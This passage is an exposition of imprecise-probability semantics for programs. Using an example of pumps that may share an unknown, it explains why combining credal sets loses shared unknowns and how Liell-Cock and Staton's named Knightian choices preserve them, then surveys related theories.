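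A planner can solve the rectangular problem first, because it takes little computation and its guarantee is valid. If that guarantee is too low, she can propose plans that include a test and evaluate each one under every model on the list. This also takes little computation, even when finding the best plan for the list is infeasible. For the valves, two short calculations show that testing earns 0.9.

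## Building large models from parts that share an unknown

In the valve problem, dynamic programming missed the best plan because it allowed the lamp and the valve to follow different models. A similar error can occur without planning, when someone builds a large model from smaller parts. If she replaces each part with its credal set and then combines the sets, she loses the information that two parts depend on the same unknown.

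### One unknown or two

Suppose a firm tosses a fair coin to send a job to its north or south workshop. Each workshop relies on a pump that nobody has tested, and the job succeeds if the pump in its workshop works. Call the outcome red if the job succeeds, green if it fails in the north workshop and blue if it fails in the south workshop. The pumps may come from one batch, in which case both work or both fail, or from two unrelated batches.

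Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, compare two small programs. Each tosses a fair coin, then returns red or green after heads and red or blue after tails. The shared program makes one Knightian choice and uses it whichever way the coin lands, while the separate program makes one choice for heads and another for tails. In the table, "works" and "fails" are the two possible results of a Knightian choice.

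| Program | Knightian choices | Red | Green | Blue | Green minus blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Both pumps work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | Both pumps fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate | Both pumps work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | North works, south fails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate | North fails, south works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate | Both pumps fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

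A Knightian choice can come out either way with any probability, so each program's credal set contains all mixtures of its rows. The shared program's set is a line segment with two extreme points, which is a diagonal of the separate program's set, a parallelogram with four extreme points.

The last column gives the expected value of a gamble that pays 1 if the north workshop fails and loses 1 if the south workshop fails. Its upper expectation is 0 for the shared program and 0.5 for the separate one. An insurer who sells this gamble for 0.1 therefore expects to gain 0.1 if the pumps come from one batch, but she may expect to lose as much as 0.4 if they don't. She can't detect this difference by comparing the probabilities of events, because every event has the same lower and upper probability under both programs, as was the case with Halpern's two bags of marbles.

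### One credal set per workshop

Now suppose the firm stores a separate credal set for each workshop. The north workshop's set contains every distribution over red and green, and the south workshop's contains every distribution over red and blue. These sets are the same whether or not the pumps come from one batch. Because the coin is fair, the firm combines them by averaging each member of the north set with each member of the south set. These averages form the parallelogram, which is correct for separate pumps and too large for a shared batch.

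The problem here comes from losing the information about which members belong together, not from convexity. Even if each workshop's set contains only the two extreme cases, "works" and "fails", combining every member of one set with every member of the other still gives the four rows of the separate program. Taking the convex hull *after* pairing the members correctly leaves upper expectations unchanged.

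Credal networks, which are Bayesian networks with a credal set in place of each conditional distribution, usually assume that no such links exist. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) requires these sets to be *separately specified*, which means that the set for one value of a variable's parents does not constrain the set for another value. In the example, the distributions after heads and after tails would have to vary independently. Separate specification is the same kind of condition as rectangularity in planning. The paper defends it as a natural way to express imprecise probabilities, and adds that sets without it cause difficulties with conditional independence. The assumption suits an expert who gives a range for each probability, but it rules out the link between pumps from a shared batch.

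### Three rules that make the programs equal

One might expect a careful programming language to distinguish the two programs without any special device. Liell-Cock and Staton show that it can't if it obeys three rules that programmers normally take for granted:

- Reordering: two steps can change places if neither uses the other's result.
- Discarding: a step whose result nobody uses can be removed or added.
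- Branching: if both branches of an "if" statement begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the "if", and it can also move back into the branches.

Starting from the shared program, which makes a choice x and then tosses the coin, the rules lead to the separate program:

1. By reordering, toss the coin first and then make the choice x.
2. By branching, move the choice into the branches, so that the heads branch and the tails branch each begin by making a choice x.
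3. In the tails branch, call the choice y. The label of a variable makes no difference to what a program does.
4. By discarding, add an unused choice y to the heads branch and an unused choice x to the tails branch.
5. By branching, move x and y in front of the "if", since both branches now begin with them.
6. By reordering, toss the coin last. This is the separate program.

The trouble starts at step 2. One choice becomes two pieces of program text, and nothing marks them as the same choice.

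The result is even worse if we add another natural-looking rule, that exchanging the two results of a Knightian choice makes no difference because nothing is known about either. Take a program that does t or u according to a Knightian choice. We can add a fair coin toss that has no effect and then exchange the two results if it lands tails. By reordering, we can make the Knightian choice first. If it comes out one way, heads leads to t and tails to u, and if it comes out the other way, heads leads to u and tails to t. Either way, the program does t or u with probability 1/2 each, so the Knightian choice has become a fair coin toss. Someone who knew nothing about Kyburg's coin became almost certain about a million tosses in the same way, except that the 1/2 there came from an assumption about the coin and here it comes from the rules.

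*Mixed powerdomains for probability and nondeterminism* (2016) describes a related collapse. It considers the rule that a Knightian choice between x and a random choice of y or z always equals a random choice between the Knightian choices "x or y" and "x or z". Adding this rule to the usual ones for random and Knightian choices leaves both kinds of choice without numerical weights, so a coin's bias no longer matters unless it is 0 or 1.

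### What convex sets give up

The usual convex-set semantics interprets each program as a convex set of distributions. It allows discarding and branching but not reordering, so the derivation fails at step 1. When the choice comes before the toss, the shared program's set is the line segment. Moving the choice after the toss enlarges the set to the parallelogram, because the choice can then depend on how the coin landed.

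Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) give an example of the effect in *noDice*, a language for such programs. A program makes a Knightian choice between true and false, tosses a coin that gives true with probability 2/3, and reports whether the two agree. The probability of agreement is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin toss comes first, the range is 0 to 1, since the choice can always match the toss or always differ from it. Gürtler and Kaminski note that nondeterministic choices can depend on past outcomes but not on future ones.

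This is the right behaviour if the person making the choice watches what happens. Their main example is a vehicle crossing a runway while a plane comes in to land. At each of three steps, the driver can pick a slow speed, which gives a 50% chance of moving on to the next position, or a fast one, which gives a 75% chance. After three readings from an imperfect sensor, which suggest that the vehicle has crossed, the highest probability that it is still on the runway is about 3.6%. The driver can choose a new speed at each step, so separate choices are appropriate. They also make little difference here, since the same calculation gives about 3.55% if the driver has to keep one speed throughout.

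For the pumps the extra freedom is wrong. Whether the batch is sound doesn't depend on which workshop the coin selects.

### Naming the choices

Liell-Cock and Staton's remedy is to give each Knightian choice a name and keep the names until the model is complete. It works in four steps:

1. Name every Knightian choice. Choices with the same name have the same result, and choices with different names have nothing to do with each other. In the shared program, both branches use the name a₁. In the separate program, the tails branch uses a₂.
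2. Treat a program as a function that takes a setting of its names, meaning a true or false value for each, and returns one ordinary distribution. The table of pumps lists two such functions, one with two settings and one with four.
3. When one program follows another, require that they have no names in common, and give the combined program the names of both. For each setting, combine the distributions by the ordinary rules of probability. To use a component twice with a new unknown each time, rename its choices. The two branches of an "if" may share a name, because only one of them runs.
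4. At the end, drop the names and allow any probability distribution over the settings. This produces the convex hull of the function's values.

All three rules hold for named programs, because for each setting the program contains only ordinary probability, where the rules are valid. But the derivation now fails at step 4. After step 2, both branches make the choice a₁, and calling its result y in one branch doesn't change that name. Step 4 would put a second a₁ in a branch that already has one, which the ban on common names forbids. The two results of a choice can still be exchanged, but only in every use of the name at once. The derivation therefore can't exchange them in the tails branch alone, which is how it turned ignorance into a fair coin.

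### Tighter bounds

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that keeping names never loosens the bounds. Suppose two programs each have finitely many outcomes and finitely many Knightian choices, and the second uses the first one's result. Combining them with names and taking the convex hull at the end gives a set that lies inside the one obtained by replacing each program with its credal sets and combining those. So keeping the names never raises a gamble's upper expectation or lowers its lower expectation.

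The proof compares the settings each method allows. Suppose the second program makes one Knightian choice and the first can end in ten ways. With names, the second program has two settings. Combining credal sets allows a separate choice for each of the ten endings, as if there were ten names, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. These include the two settings in which all ten choices agree, so the larger set contains the smaller.

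The gap can remain even if the tosses have separate unknowns. For example, the bet that two tosses of the 0.2-or-0.8 coin differ has upper expectation 0.32 if a program chooses one coin and tosses it twice, and 0.68 if it makes two choices with different names. Combining one credal set per toss gives 0.8, because the second coin can then depend on the first result. If an opponent can see that result, the programmer can express this with names by giving the second toss one name after heads and another after tails. She can therefore use names to specify what an opponent knows before choosing, whereas combining credal sets always assumes that he knows every result so far.

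To get 0.32 in Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 language, the programmer has to make the Knightian choice once, store its result, and use it to set the bias of both tosses of one unknown coin. Calling "interval" twice describes two unknown coins, because each call hides its choice and returns only the result of the toss. Repeating a name along one path produces an error, because it could mean either reusing the earlier result or drawing again from the same unknown source.

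### No further forgetting

Two named programs can have the same credal set at the end and still be different functions. Suppose another theory obeys the three rules for named choices, accepts every named program in a way that respects how programs combine, and still determines the convex set of each complete program. By the maximality theorem, that theory can't equate any two programs that the theory of names distinguishes.

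For example, let both of the following programs have the names a₁ and a₂:

| Setting of a₁ and a₂ | Chance of heads, program F | Chance of heads, program G |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a₁ true, a₂ false | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| a₁ false, a₂ true | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both false | 0.2 | 0.2 |

F and G have the same credal set, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. But either could be part of a larger program that tosses a fair coin, runs F or G after heads, and reports the setting of the names after tails. Each setting then gives a distribution that puts half its probability on its own label, so every setting is a corner of the larger program's hull. The hulls for F and G differ because, when a₁ is true and a₂ is false, F returns heads with probability 0.25 and G with probability 0.4. A theory that treated F and G as equal would therefore either give the wrong convex set for the larger program or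 break one of the rules for combining parts. The proof uses this construction for all programs.

The function G also keeps information about a single coin that the hull loses, because its only values are the two original coins, while F includes a fair one. Someone who is certain that the coin is A or B can therefore skip the last step and check G one setting at a time. This reading of a Knightian choice is narrower than the one Liell-Cock and Staton intend, since they allow its result to have any probability.

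### Other records of choices

Other theories record coin tosses instead of Knightian choices, for a reason related to why convex sets became popular. Suppose an opponent picks red or green, and we list only those two possibilities, without mixtures. If the program first tosses a fair coin that has no other use, the opponent can pick red after heads and green after tails, which adds a distribution with a half chance of each colour. The unused toss has changed the program's meaning. Taking the convex hull removes the difference, because the original set then contains the mixtures too.

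Varacca and Winskel accept the difference instead. Their *indexed valuations* list each random path with its probability, even if several paths end in the same outcome. As *A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (2018) explains, this means dropping the law that a random choice between A and A equals A. A simple map recovers the ordinary probabilities by adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead to each outcome. *Monads and Distributive Laws in Substructural Contexts* (2026) obtains indexed valuations from a general method for refining a theory of probability until it can be combined with sets of possibilities, so they are less ad hoc than they first appeared.

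Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, keep Liell-Cock and Staton's functions but leave out the names. A program with *a* Knightian choices is a list of 2ᵃ tables of ordinary probabilities. They give a complete set of equations for proving that two diagrams of such programs mean the same thing. Each Knightian choice written in a program is a new one, and a programmer can reuse its result only by storing it. The shared program is therefore easy to write with the choice before the toss, but moving that choice into the two branches turns it into the separate program.

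| Theory | Reordering | Discarding | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex sets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indexed valuations | No | Not for coin tosses | Yes |
| Lists without names | Yes | Yes | Not for Knightian choices |
| Named choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two further works extend the idea beyond small programs. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) builds a theory of systems that interact over time, and can treat imprecise probability by naming Knightian choices in the same way. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) concerns choices that the programmer controls, and uses distributions over collections of results where the other theories use collections of distributions. Two automata, which are machines that accept or reject words, usually count as equivalent if they accept each word with the same probability.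 Joint distributions also distinguish a machine that accepts both of two words or neither, each half the time, from one that accepts each word independently half the time.

### The price of names, and who chooses them

The number of settings doubles with every name. Liell-Cock and Staton argue that many models need only a few names, but reusing a component can add them quickly. In one of their examples, a robot has an unknown chance of moving forwards and another of moving backwards, so each move adds two names. Two moves give 16 settings, of which only six are corners of the final credal set, and ten moves would give about a million. No method can avoid this growth in general, because computing the exact bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

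Their 2026 language offers two methods that need less computation. The first adjusts the probabilities of the Knightian choices step by step to raise or lower the expected payoff. It can stop at a value that isn't the true extreme, and in a test on urns with increasing numbers of colours, it stayed accurate only up to nine. The second replaces each unknown with a range and computes bounds in a single pass. These bounds are always valid, but the method treats each outcome separately and so loses the link between outcomes that the names were meant to preserve. With a payoff of 10 for green and −10 for blue, it gives the shared program a range from −5 to 5, although the expected payoff is exactly 0.

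Both theorems assume finitely many outcomes and choices. A program with a loop might make any number of Knightian choices before it stops, so its credal set may have infinitely many corners. Liell-Cock and Staton leave this case and infinite outcome spaces to future work.

The programmer supplies the names, and no proof can check that they match the world. The compiler rejects a name that occurs twice on one path but allows the same name in two branches, which is how a program expresses a shared unknown. If the pumps come from one batch and the programmer gives them two names, the bounds are still valid, because they cover the settings in which the names agree, but they are too wide. If the pumps come from unrelated batches and she gives them one name, the program will compute that "green minus blue" is worth exactly 0, when it could be worth 0.5. A modeller who isn't sure whether two parts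 share an unknown should therefore give them different names, and merge the names only when she has evidence that the parts are linked.
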